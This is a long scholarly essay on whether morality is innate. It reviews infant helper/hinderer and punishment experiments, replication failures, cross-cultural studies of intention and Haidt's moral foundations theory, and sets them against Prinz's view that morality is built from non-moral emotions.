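Infants cannot say whom they blame, so researchers record what they reach for or look at. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden shape with eyes trying and failing to climb a hill. A "helper" pushed it up from behind and a "hinderer" pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each infant both characters. Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds and all twelve 6-month-olds reached for the helper. In a further experiment, most infants preferred a neutral character to the hinderer, which suggested that they avoided the hinderer as well as favouring the helper.

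Larger tests have not confirmed this. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, repeated the hill experiment with a common procedure and a plan registered in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the condition that matched the original show, 49.34% chose the helper, as expected if they chose at random. The consortium concluded that the preference for the helper in this show is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

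Smaller, earlier replication attempts had also found no preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated video and had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have since defended the broader finding in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. They acknowledge the failures but point out that infants have favoured helpful, protective or fair characters in many experiments with different agents, stories and measures. They also cite meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, and say that the preference remains robust when the failures are included. They argue that some stories work better than others. In the one they prefer, a puppet drops a ball, and another puppet either gives it back or runs off with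 it.

The variety of experiments is a fair point, since a quirk of the hill show could not explain results from a quite different story. The pooled estimates are less reassuring, because one of the two meta-analyses they cite dates from 2018, before the ManyBabies result, and pooling cannot correct for studies that laboratories ran but never published. Doubts also extend beyond the hill show. Hamlin and Wynn found that 75% of 9-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another to open a box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) describes two attempts to reproduce that result, and Woo and colleagues list the study among the failures.

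Woo and colleagues also report new data from showing 11-month-olds recordings of the ball story over Zoom. The infants looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. This preference became unreliable when a puppet acted out of character in even one of five scenes, whereas an adult can easily tell that a neighbour who helps four times and hinders once is mostly helpful. When the inconsistent scene came last, one planned analysis found a preference for the more helpful puppet, but others did not. When it came first, the infants showed no sign of a preference.

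Even newborns may tell the two kinds of act apart. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed 5-day-olds pairs of looping videos, such as one figure helping another beside one hindering another. The newborns looked longer at the helpful scene, but only when the figures seemed to be interacting. They had hardly any social experience to learn from, so this would be strong evidence of organisation in advance of experience if other laboratories can repeat the result, but given what happened to the hill show, it is too early to rely on it.

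The ManyBabies result doesn't prove that infants are indifferent to hindering. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first ten years, reports that only some infant findings replicate well and that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods. A six-month-old's choice between two toys is a crude measure, especially when the infant is tired.

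### What liking a puppet could mean

If the preference is real, infants can distinguish helping from hindering even when neither affects them, and they respond more warmly to the helper. Both could be early ingredients of blame. But an infant can avoid the hinderer without holding it responsible for a wrong, just as a child can avoid a barking dog without thinking the dog has done wrong.

Liking and moral judgment can differ in young children. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* found that 3- and 4-year-olds followed puppets' intentions less consistently when asked which puppet they liked than when asked which was nicer or should be punished. The researchers suggest that some children may have preferred how one puppet looked. When an infant reaches for a puppet, the choice is much closer to saying which one it likes than to making a moral judgment.

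Infants may also be learning about relationships rather than character. According to *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, several findings that researchers have taken as evidence that infants see agents as "nice" or "mean" could instead show that infants are tracking whether two agents are close. A baby who sees one puppet help another might conclude only that the two are friends.

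The preference may also be partly self-interested, since infants depend on others for everything and have good reason to stay near those who help. A preference for useful companions is not a moral emotion on Haidt's definition, even if the infant forms it after watching strangers.

### Punishing an aggressor

An infant who punished a wrongdoer would be doing something closer to blaming. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) gave 8-month-olds a way to punish by looking. An eye tracker recorded where each infant looked on a screen, and when the infant looked at an object for half a second, a stone fell and crushed it. After some practice, the infants had ten trials with two geometric figures that had eyes. They then watched a film in which one figure chased and hit the other, and had ten more trials.

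Each of five experiments tested 24 infants. In the first, infants looked more at the aggressor after the film than before it, but the evidence was weak because the data were only about 2.5 times as probable if the film had an effect as if it had none. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with new infants, and this time the ratio was about 24 to 1, which counts as strong evidence.

The other three experiments tested simpler explanations. Infants might look at an aggressor only because they find it interesting, so in one version the objects fell softly and did no damage. In another, the stone hit the figure they were looking at only half the time, so infants could still watch an aggressor they expected to be crushed but could not control what happened. Infants did not shift towards the aggressor in either version. The softer version is especially important because looking normally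 counts as a sign of liking. Woo and colleagues interpret longer looks at a helper as approval, while Kanakogi and colleagues interpret more looks at an aggressor as punishment. The second interpretation is plausible only if the infants know what effect their looking has.

The last control is the weakest. The researchers removed the figures' eyes and their ability to move by themselves, so that the film showed objects colliding instead of one figure attacking another. Infants showed no clear shift towards the object that caused the collisions, but the evidence for no shift was weak, and a direct comparison found no clear difference between this version and the main experiments. Some infants may have been reacting to a collision, but Kanakogi and colleagues suggest instead that some still saw the objects as alive.

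The researchers also concede that infants might have wanted the two figures treated equally, and so squashed the aggressor because the victim had been squashed. They cannot tell whether infants knew they were punishing anyone. Even so, they argue that the motive for punishment is probably intrinsic rather than culturally learned. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the gaze of 48 infants, who had already had eight months to see how adults react to hitting. The experiments also did not measure anger. An infant could drop a stone on an aggressor out of anger, out of fear or to stop the hitting.

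The evidence from older children is easier to interpret. Kanakogi and colleagues cite studies in which 19-month-olds took treats away from a character that had behaved badly, and in which young children protested about a wrong or told on the wrongdoer. When children could either take a stolen object from the thief or return it to its owner, they preferred to return it. By the age of six, children give up some of their own resources to punish someone who has been unfair to another child. This is hard to explain as self-interest, so it fits Haidt's definition of a moral emotion much better than an infant's gaze does. It still doesn't prove that the child is angry. She may be applying a rule about fairness, or doing what she thinks adults would approve of.

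### Guilt and teaching

Guilt seems to appear in the second and third years, but in a toddler it is hard to distinguish from fear of a scolding. Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues, in *Guilt in Young Children* (2002), gave children supposedly precious objects that were rigged to fall apart. They repeated the test at about ages 2, 3 and 4. Many children looked away, squirmed or hung their heads. More fearful children reacted more strongly, while children whose mothers relied more on force and commands reacted less. Children who had shown more guilt tended to break fewer rules later.

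These children had not been careless, so on the path model they deserved no blame, yet they behaved as if the damage was their fault. Early guilt therefore seems to depend on the outcome, as young children's judgements of other people often do. An adult who breaks a friend's vase by accident may also feel guilty, but she can tell herself that it wasn't her fault.

A toddler who tries to mend a broken toy might act out of guilt or out of sympathy for its owner. Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tried to separate these motives in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior* (2016) by varying who had caused the damage. Three-year-olds tried harder to repair it when they had caused it themselves, but two-year-olds did not clearly show this pattern. If the difference reflects guilt, children have at least a rough version of the self-directed half of Prinz's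 moral sentiment by age three. The study does not show that they connect this feeling with a general rule, such as one that would also make them angry at another child for the same act.

Kochanska's finding about mothers suggests that upbringing affects guilt, but the direction of cause is uncertain. A mother may use more force because her child seems untroubled by what he has done, and parents and children also share genes. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* links encouragement and praise early in the second year to children's helping, so even though helping appears very early, it does not develop without adult involvement.

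Adults probably have most influence over what counts as an excuse. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect people to justify the blame they express. A child encounters these standards whenever she complains about her brother and her mother asks whether he did it on purpose. She learns from the question that purpose matters in her family. Adults may also train a child's emotions when they correct her, but she can learn to offer a better excuse without feeling any differently.

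### How much intention counts elsewhere

If families and communities teach people what excuses a wrong, societies should differ in how much they care about intention. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested this in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), which *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* calls the largest systematic experiment of its kind. They read people in ten societies the same kinds of story about wrongs such as theft, battery and the poisoning of a well, and varied whether the person had acted on purpose. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or farmers, and two were Western, one urban and one rural.

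People in all ten societies that Barrett and colleagues studied gave some weight to intention or mitigating circumstances, but how much varied widely between societies and with the kind of wrong. People on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, gave intention very little weight. The researchers concluded that the heavy emphasis on intention in large industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

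*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* also describes an experiment by McNamara and colleagues that helps to explain the Yasawan result. Indigenous iTaukei Fijians on the island have a norm of mental opacity, which means they avoid speculating about what others are thinking. They judged accidental harms more severely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But when the experimenters prompted participants to focus on a character's thoughts, the iTaukei changed their judgements more than the other groups did. They could evidently use information about other minds, but seem not to do so by default when judging an act.

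Barrett's results are hard to reconcile with the nativist view that people are born with a rule excusing accidents. They fit better with a weaker nativist view, that people are born ready to notice intentions and each society decides how much intentions should count. But they also fit the view that children understand intentions for ordinary reasons and learn from adults when to apply that understanding to blame.

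### The three questions applied to blame

The case that anger is inborn is stronger than the case that guilt is. The simple anger of a thwarted baby probably develops in everyone. It is less clear whether anger on a stranger's behalf does too, because researchers have mostly inferred it from what children do to wrongdoers. Guilt may also develop reliably, but by the time it appears, children have had plenty of experience of adults' reactions, and the evidence comes from a narrow range of families.

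Children may have an early sensitivity to hitting and hindering that triggers blame. If the findings about newborns and gaze hold up, that sensitivity is partly organised before experience. The evidence is now weaker than it looked in 2007. Children have to learn many of the other triggers, such as theft. Judging by how much societies differ, they also learn how far an accident excuses someone.

The evidence is weakest for an inborn tie between blame and moral rules. The concepts behind a judgement of blame also apply well outside morality, so they do not show that blame has a dedicated mechanism in Prinz's sense. None of the infant experiments tested for self-blame, which Prinz also requires for a moral sentiment, and an 8-month-old who drops a stone on an aggressor may still show no remorse after hitting her brother.

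## Haidt's case for innately prepared moral domains

The infant experiments were mostly about helping, hindering and hitting, but people also condemn disrespect, cheating and sexual impurity. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) proposed that children come prepared to react to all of these. On their view, evolution supplied a readiness to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of behaviour, rather than rules such as "repay your debts", and each culture builds its own morality out of those flashes.

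### Four modules

Haidt and Joseph began with five books and articles. Two described what human societies have in common, two described how they differ, and one described the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, then counted how many of the five works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on other research, because Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and many traditional societies have moral laws about food, sex, menstruation and corpses. Agreement among the five works can suggest which moral domains might be innate, but it doesn't show that any of them are present at birth.

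Haidt and his colleagues suggest that a module underlies each domain, meaning a small mental mechanism that evolved to deal with a recurring problem and responds quickly and automatically to particular triggers. For example, mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more surviving children than mothers who did not. The triggers that a module evolved to respond to are its "proper domain", and everything that sets it off today is its "actual domain".

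| Module | Triggers it evolved for | Examples of what triggers it now | Emotions | Virtues built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Suffering and vulnerability of one's own children | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion | Kindness, compassion |
| Hierarchy | Size and strength, domination, protection | Bosses, gods | Resentment, or respect and awe | Obedience, deference, loyalty |
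| Reciprocity | Cheating or cooperation in joint ventures, food sharing | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger and guilt, or gratitude | Fairness, justice, trustworthiness |
| Purity | People with diseases or parasites, waste products | Taboo ideas, such as communism or racism | Disgust | Cleanliness, purity, chastity |

The two sets of triggers can differ. A man who loses his coin in a vending machine gets angry as if the machine had cheated him, although he knows that it can't cheat anyone. The reaction is usually weaker than a full emotion. Someone who reads about a swindler in the newspaper, for example, may feel only brief disapproval.

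### What "prepared" means

The idea of preparedness comes from research on fear. Haidt and Joseph say that people are born with few fears but easily come to fear snakes, spiders or open spaces. It is very hard to make anyone afraid of flowers, or even of knives and fire, which are dangerous.

Graham and colleagues rely on an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook. Young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake. After one viewing, they were afraid of it too. Other young monkeys watched an adult react with fear to plastic flowers, but did not become afraid of them. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but if they had simply copied whatever adults feared, they would have become afraid of flowers as well.

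Graham and colleagues expect moral learning to work the same way. They think children easily learn to want revenge by watching people get angry at unfair treatment, but may not learn to love their enemies even after hearing every Sunday for twenty years about a man who loved his. This is plausible, but it is an analogy, not an experiment. A simpler explanation is that a child who already gets angry when someone hurts her needs little encouragement to want revenge, whether or not she has a module for reciprocity.

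### How much is left to culture

Haidt and Joseph call their view a modified nativism. They think a child needs little or no teaching to react to a module's central triggers, such as another child's distressed face or a large man staring down at her, but a great deal to react to everything else her culture attaches to that module.

Graham and colleagues compare two girls. One grows up in a traditional Hindu household, where she often bows to elders, guests and gods. As an adult, she bows automatically when she meets a respected politician. The other grows up in a secular American household and never acquires the habit, though she may still find it awkward to call an old man by his first name. On their account, both girls started with the same readiness to learn about rank, but only the first had many chances to use it.

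Cultures can also use one module to counteract another. Haidt and Joseph think that adults who want to make children cruel to some group will probably present the group as dirty or as cheats, as Hitler did with the Jews. The same virtue can draw on different modules, as loyalty to a friend draws on reciprocity and loyalty to a chief on hierarchy. Cultures also group virtues in ways the modules don't require. The pre-Islamic Arab ideal of *hamasa* combined bravery in battle, patience in misfortune, persistence in revenge and protection of the weak, although a person could easily have some of these qualities without the others.

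This flexibility makes the theory harder to test. Many hunter-gatherer societies are egalitarian, which looks like evidence against an inborn sense of hierarchy. Graham and colleagues reply that these societies actively suppress people who try to dominate, and that hierarchies emerge quickly once people take up farming. They may be right, but if a culture can suppress a module, then a society without the corresponding morality doesn't refute the theory, and the evidence for innateness has to come from elsewhere.

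### From modules to foundations

In a footnote, the 2004 essay mentioned a possible fifth module for loyalty to one's own group. By 2013 the proposal had become moral foundations theory, with five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (the new name for purity). Its proponents never claimed that the list was complete. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a further foundation or show that they should merge or drop an existing one. Nobody won the full prize, but the proponents paid $500 each for proposals about liberty, waste and ownership.

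Critics objected that the list was arbitrary, since it came from a reading of five works. Graham and colleagues responded with five tests for a foundation:

1. People condemn others over it even when they are not affected, for instance in gossip.
2. Violations produce quick, automatic feelings.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, with extra weight for hunter-gatherers, whose lives may be closer to those of early humans.
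4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, either in other primates or in children too young to have learned it.
5. An evolutionary model explains how it benefited those who had it.

The fourth test matters most for innateness. Graham and colleagues point out that every society has found ways to carry water, yet nobody thinks water-carrying is innate. Every society may also have invented turn-taking because it is a good way to divide scarce things.

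Some foundations meet this test much better than others. For loyalty, Graham and colleagues cited coalitions among chimpanzees and infants' preference for members of their own group. For fairness, they cited infants' sensitivity to unequal shares but admitted that the primate evidence was disputed. For authority, they had evidence from primates but none from infants. For care, they cited empathy in primates and the 2007 hill experiment with helpers and hinderers, whose result the much larger ManyBabies study failed to reproduce. For sanctity, they had no evidence from infants and knew of no sign of disgust or sensitivity to contamination in other primates. They suggested that this foundation may have evolved alongside religion in the last 100,000 to 200,000 years.

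### Surveys across cultures

Most early evidence came from a questionnaire that asked people what they consider when they judge right and wrong. On average, people in Asia scored slightly higher on loyalty and sanctity than people in the West, but they had all answered in English on an American website. A later analysis of a short version found that people in 27 countries responded to the questions in such different ways that researchers could not meaningfully compare the countries' scores.

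In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues tried to fix this. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study. The researchers wrote a new questionnaire and gave it, in local languages, to 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 200 in each. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how well each of 50 statements described them. The researchers then dropped 14 statements that did not clearly belong to a single concern, which left 36.

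The answers fell into six concerns in every country. Fairness split into equality, the view that everyone should have roughly the same, and proportionality, the view that those who contribute more should get more. The two were only weakly related (an average correlation of 0.21), and unrelated in Belgium. In 2013 Graham and colleagues had rejected equality as a separate foundation, arguing that it was just fairness among people who had contributed equally. The change shows that researchers revise the theory in response to evidence, and that the number of foundations depends a good deal on how they write the questions.

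Purity was the concern most closely tied to culture. Average scores ran from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the higher its people tended to score on purity (a correlation of 0.43, against 0.25 or less for the other five concerns). Purity was also the only concern that failed the researchers' test of whether scores mean the same thing in different countries, so they advise caution in comparing the averages. Respondents differed most over a statement that the human body is like a temple with something sacred inside.

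The purity statements are a further problem for the nativist reading. The two that contributed most to the score were about the virtue of chastity and admiration for people who stay virgins until marriage. None was about rotting food, disease or contamination, the triggers the module supposedly evolved to respond to. On purity, Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. A high score may therefore reflect what someone's religion teaches about sex more than any readiness to feel disgust.

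Haidt's defenders can reply that the theory predicts this kind of variation. If cultures revise a shared first draft, we should find the same concerns everywhere, with different emphasis in each place, which is roughly what Atari and colleagues found. But we should also find this if all societies face similar problems and teach their children similar solutions. The sample can't separate the two explanations because, as the researchers acknowledge in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), it included only people educated enough to complete a survey online. Graham and colleagues consider hunter-gatherers more informative.

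### Twins and genes

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably contribute to differences in it. Kevin Smith and colleagues used this method in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2016) and found little evidence that scores on the moral foundations are heritable. Individuals' scores changed considerably over time. But in *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (2023), which combined two samples of twins, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates estimated that genes account for about half of the variation in a broad concern for individuals (care and fairness) and about two-thirds of the variation in a broad concern for the group (loyalty, authority and purity). They also found separate genetic influences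 on care, fairness and purity, but not on loyalty or authority.

A defender of Haidt can blame the first result on the questionnaire. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that the items for each foundation in the original version often correlated weakly with one another, and a noisy measure makes identical twins look less alike than they are.

Neither result settles whether the foundations are innate. Heritability measures how far genes explain the *differences* between people, so a first draft of morality that everybody shares could show no heritability at all. For example, genes build human legs, yet the number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two have lost one through accident or illness. Purity scores, in turn, would be heritable even without an inborn purity domain if genes made some people more easily disgusted than others and their societies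 taught them to treat disgusting things as wrong. Graham and colleagues list the heritability of personality among the findings that have helped nativism, but it supports their own theory less than they imply.

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that claims about innate foundations are hand-waving unless they fit with findings from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. Graham and colleagues accepted the developmental test but refused to name genes. In 2013 they wrote that nobody could find genes that explained even 5% of the variation in height, so it was unreasonable to ask for the genes behind loyalty. That example is now out of date, because in 2022 geneticists reported common variants that account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. The point is still fair, since people had good reason to think that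 height depended on genes long before anyone had found them.

### Harm as the only foundation

The psychologist Kurt Gray accepts that people condemn many kinds of act, but he doubts that separate mechanisms are responsible. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (2012), he, Liane Young and Adam Waytz argue that people understand all wrongdoing through one template, in which somebody intentionally causes harm and somebody else suffers it. The writer Sam Harris similarly argues that a believer who condemns desecrating a Qur'an almost certainly expects the act to bring harm on himself or his community, in this world or the next.

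Graham and colleagues reply that a theory can explain everything in terms of harm only if it stretches "harm" to cover whatever people think is wrong. They also cite evidence that people process different wrongs differently. Young and Rebecca Saxe found that intent mattered much more when people judged an assault than when they judged incest. In a study that recorded facial muscle activity, the muscle associated with disgust responded most to violations of sanctity, and the muscle associated with anger responded most to cruelty. Unfairness, however, produced the second-strongest disgust response, so the emotions do not correspond exactly to the domains. Graham and colleagues also rely on experiments in which a bad smell made moral judgements harsher, a result that has since come into doubt.

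Gray and Jonathan Keeney argue in *Impure, or Just Weird?* (2015) that the purity stories in these experiments tend to be stranger and less serious than the harm stories. If so, people may be reacting to the strangeness.

The two sides also disagree about why people who condemn a harmless act then insist that it must have hurt someone. Haidt and Joseph think that disgust comes first and that people look for a victim afterwards to justify it. If so, people should find fewer victims when they have no time to look. But in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found that people saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly. This counts against the idea that people always need time and effort to come up with a victim. It doesn't show that they perceive harm first, because disgust could precede even a quick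 answer. The study by Haidt, Koller and Dias is also hard for Gray to explain, since being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than seeing harm in it did.

Even if Gray is right, nativism could still be true, because people might be born with one moral concern instead of five. But Haidt would be wrong that purity is a separate domain.

### Prinz's reply

Prinz is willing to grant that the four domains of the 2004 essay exist everywhere and that the emotions attached to them are innate, but he denies that this makes the domains innate, or even essentially moral. People could learn each domain by extending an emotion that evolved for another purpose.

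His main example is purity. People are naturally disgusted by rotting meat, bodily fluids, disfigurement, certain animals and other things that have little else in common. Disgust can spread to anything people come to see as similar, such as spitting, eating insects or oral sex. Suppose a society condemns some of these acts, for whatever reason. Adults point out that the acts resemble things that are already disgusting, and they train children to blame others who do them and to feel ashamed of doing them themselves. The children now have a purity domain, though they started with only disgust and an ability to learn.

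He thinks the other domains could arise in the same way, because each emotion also has non-moral uses. We feel sympathy for the sick without judging them, respect great musicians without feeling obliged to obey them, and get angry at people who are merely in our way. He also doubts that every society moralises all four domains. An anthropologist he cites reports that the Gahuku Gama of Papua New Guinea did not think it immoral to harm people outside their own group. Perhaps they cared about their obligations to one another and did not moralise suffering itself.

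The reply is most convincing for purity. Haidt and Joseph say that the purity module evolved to deal with microbes and parasites, and that violations began to produce moral intuitions once cultures had made rules about the body. This is very close to Prinz's account. Their table lists disgust as the only emotion for purity, with no shame or guilt, so it describes at most half of what Prinz calls a moral sentiment. The reply is less convincing for reciprocity, where the supposed evolved trigger is cheating itself. Prinz can say that victims of cheating get angry simply because they are frustrated, but he still has to explain why bystanders get angry too.

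Haidt and his colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that disgust turns into disapproval without much teaching. The first is that American students feel flashes of disapproval at stories about eating a dead pet, although their culture gives them little support for condemning it, and they struggle to explain why. But these students may have picked up traces of older purity rules at home or in church. The second is "cooties", a game in which children treat a classmate as contaminated and pass the contamination on by touch. Graham and colleagues note that it appears at about age 7 or 8 without encouragement from adults, even in societies that disapprove of treating people as untouchable. The game does suggest that children readily think of people as contaminated, but a child with cooties hasn't done anything wrong, and nobody expects her to feel guilty.

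Both accounts predict that children will easily learn to condemn disgusting acts, because both begin with inborn disgust. To decide between them, researchers would need a moral version of the monkey experiment. They could show children two harmless acts that no adult around them has condemned. One would be disgusting, such as letting a slug crawl over one's arm, and the other equally unpleasant but not disgusting, such as making a piercing screech in an empty room. An adult would then disapprove of each act once, in the same words. If Haidt is right, that single lesson should be enough for children to treat the slug act as morally wrong, condemning strangers for it and feeling guilty if they do it in private, while they still find the screech merely unpleasant. If Prinz is right, children should need about as much training to feel guilty about either act. Guilt is the more useful measure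 because disgust alone could make children recoil from someone with a slug on her arm, but it gives them no reason to feel guilty about doing the same thing themselves.

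## Prinz's case that morality is built from non-moral capacities

The reply to Haidt and Joseph is part of a wider argument. In his 2008 chapter, Prinz reviews the main kinds of evidence for moral nativism and concludes that none of them establishes it. He considers the case for nativism incomplete, but doesn't claim to have proved that morality is learned. He also sketches how people could build a morality out of emotions and abilities that evolved for other purposes.

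Prinz's test is whether people acquire morality through a dedicated mechanism. Each of his five animal models has a human counterpart and implies a different prediction about morality.

| Model | A human trait that may fit it | What we should find if morality fits it | What Prinz thinks we find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect behaviour | Fear of objects looming towards us | The same rules everywhere, appearing on a fixed schedule | Rules that vary enormously and no fixed schedule |
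| Wrasse changing sex | Word-order settings in grammar, if Noam Chomsky is right | A few set variants of the same rules | Countless variants |
| Starling learning songs | Forming a mental image of a typical bird or chair | Open-ended variety that ordinary learning can't explain | No good evidence that ordinary learning falls short |
| Pigeon playing a piano | Driving a car | Rules that children learn as they learn other habits | Parents everywhere shape behaviour by penalising children |
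| Fleas tossing a ball | Shooting spitballs | Older mechanisms doing a new job | Emotions such as disgust and anger put to moral use |

Prinz thinks morality is built from capacities that are not specifically moral. He compares it to religion, which appears in nearly every society, though most researchers think it grew out of other capacities, such as a good memory for exotic stories and a habit of looking for minds behind events.

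### Harm and sharing

Prinz argues that a nativist who points to a universal moral rule must show that the rule really is universal, that it has no other plausible explanation, and that the inborn capacity behind it is specific to morality. The second condition matters because most cultures have fire, clothing and marriage, yet these are unlikely to be innate. Speech perception illustrates the third. People are born able to hear the differences between speech sounds, but chinchillas can hear them too, so the ability probably didn't evolve for language.

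Prinz offers evidence that even a ban on harming innocent people, which looks like the best candidate for a universal rule, is not universal. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village, and women cheered him when he came home. Prinz also cites groups in the New Guinea highlands where homicide accounts for 20 to 35% of recorded male deaths. The Ilongot case is better evidence, because a high murder rate doesn't show that people approve of murder.

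The nativist can fall back on a weaker rule, that people must not harm others without a good reason. Prinz thinks this rule is empty unless somebody can say which reasons count, since "don't whistle without a good reason" would be just as universal. People have harmed one another for punishment, beauty, conquest and fun.

But people who whistle don't usually think they owe anyone an explanation. If people everywhere expect a justification for harm and not for whistling, the weaker rule has some content. The legal scholar John Mikhail, who commented on another chapter in the same volume, offers evidence that the list of accepted reasons is fairly short. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he found that cultures accept much the same excuses for killing: self-defence, necessity, duress, insanity, provocation and a few others. This finding is a problem for Prinz's claim that the exceptions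 are open-ended, though less so where the victims are outsiders, as they were for the Ilongot. It doesn't show that the list is inborn, since societies face similar disputes and copy one another's laws.

Prinz thinks societies have rules against harm because a society without them would fall apart. He also thinks people are naturally sociable and care about their friends, which makes such rules easier to adopt. Liking other people gives us a reason to object when somebody hurts them, even though it is not a moral attitude.

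His evidence on sharing comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had people in fifteen small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. Chapman and colleagues used the same game to test responses to unfair offers. Western players offer about 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%. Prinz attributes the difference to how people make a living. The Machiguenga forage and keep small family farms, so they seldom depend on people outside the family. People in societies that trade heavily, farm on a large scale or hunt very large animals tend to make more equal offers.

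These figures are good evidence against an inborn idea of the fair share, but weaker evidence against an inborn readiness to share, because people in all fifteen societies offered far more than 1%. Prinz replies that people have ordinary reasons to share, since sharing wins friends and makes theft less likely. He also cites theorists who argue that genes for generosity towards non-relatives would die out because stingy individuals would exploit the generous ones. A culture, they argue, can teach almost everyone to be generous at the same time.

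Prinz isn't consistent about this. Later in the chapter he grants that humans have a biological predisposition to reciprocate, and he lists it among the innate tendencies that morality may build on. If the argument about stingy genes were sound, that predisposition would be hard to explain. His overall case doesn't need the argument, because he only has to show that the predisposition is not yet moral.

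### Avoiding and condemning

Incest looks like a harder case for Prinz. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit harmful genetic conditions, so natural selection would favour people who avoided incest, and most societies do avoid it within the immediate family. Prinz accepts this but denies that it gives us an innate moral rule, because avoiding something is different from condemning it. Rotten food disgusts us, but somebody who accidentally eats mouldy bread doesn't feel ashamed, and nobody blames her. People also hardly need a rule against something they already avoid.

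On Prinz's view, a society turns the avoidance of incest into a taboo by punishing people who commit it and training them to feel ashamed. Because this takes effort, some societies would be expected to have no taboo. Prinz cites a survey by Nancy Thornhill in which only 44% of a large and varied sample of cultures had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. Rules about more distant relatives vary even more. Many people in the West find marriage between cousins revolting, but about 20% of married couples worldwide are cousins, and in one study 57% of Pakistani couples were first cousins.

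The 44% figure supports Prinz less than it seems to, because a society can lack an explicit rule against something its members would condemn at once if it happened. We would need to know how people in the other 56% of societies react when they hear that a neighbour has slept with his sister. Prinz is right if they are disgusted but blame nobody, but if they are outraged, the rule is missing only because nobody had needed to state it.

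The psychologist Debra Lieberman found that people who had lived with a sibling for longer in childhood were more disgusted by the thought of sex with that sibling. They also condemned incest between other people's siblings more strongly. Living together can affect a person's aversion without any teaching about incest. This seems to have happened on Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. So the aversion may turn into condemnation more easily than Prinz suggests. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is less impressed by the link with condemnation, because he would expect an upbringing that made people especially averse to incest to make them especially critical of others too.

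### Modules, stages and monkeys

A part of the brain that worked only on moral problems would be good evidence of a dedicated mechanism. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two evolutionary psychologists, claim to have found a mechanism for catching cheats. They used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cases to check against an "if... then" statement. When told that women who eat salad drink diet soda, most people check the women eating salad. They forget to check the women who aren't drinking diet soda, any of whom might be eating salad. But if the rule is that children must have a clean room to watch television, people immediately think to check the children with dirty rooms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that the success rate is typically below a third for ordinary statements, but 76% for a rule that anyone who borrows a car must fill the tank.

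Prinz objects that the salad statement describes a regularity, whereas the television statement is a rule that people can break. We have feelings about broken rules, and we have reasons to look for culprits. People also do well on problems about rules that are merely prudent, such as unloading any guns kept in the house, which suggests a general ability to reason about rules. Cosmides and Tooby reply that there are two modules, one for cheating and one for prudence. They point to a patient with brain damage who did badly only on the cheating problems. But his injuries were extensive, and he had other social difficulties, such as failing to recognise a faux pas.

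The reviewer doubts that the difference between a rule and a regularity matters much, since both versions require people to look for cases that don't fit. He wonders whether people try harder when somebody might be cheating, and suspects that many more would solve the ordinary version if a million dollars depended on it. This explanation would also count against a module for detecting cheats, though the motivation to try harder could still be innate.

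Prinz finds the same weakness in the evidence from brain scans. In one study, pictures of assaults and abandoned children activated some regions more than pictures of wounds and dangerous animals did, but those regions are also active during other social tasks. He treats psychopathy as a general lack of negative emotion rather than damage to a moral module.

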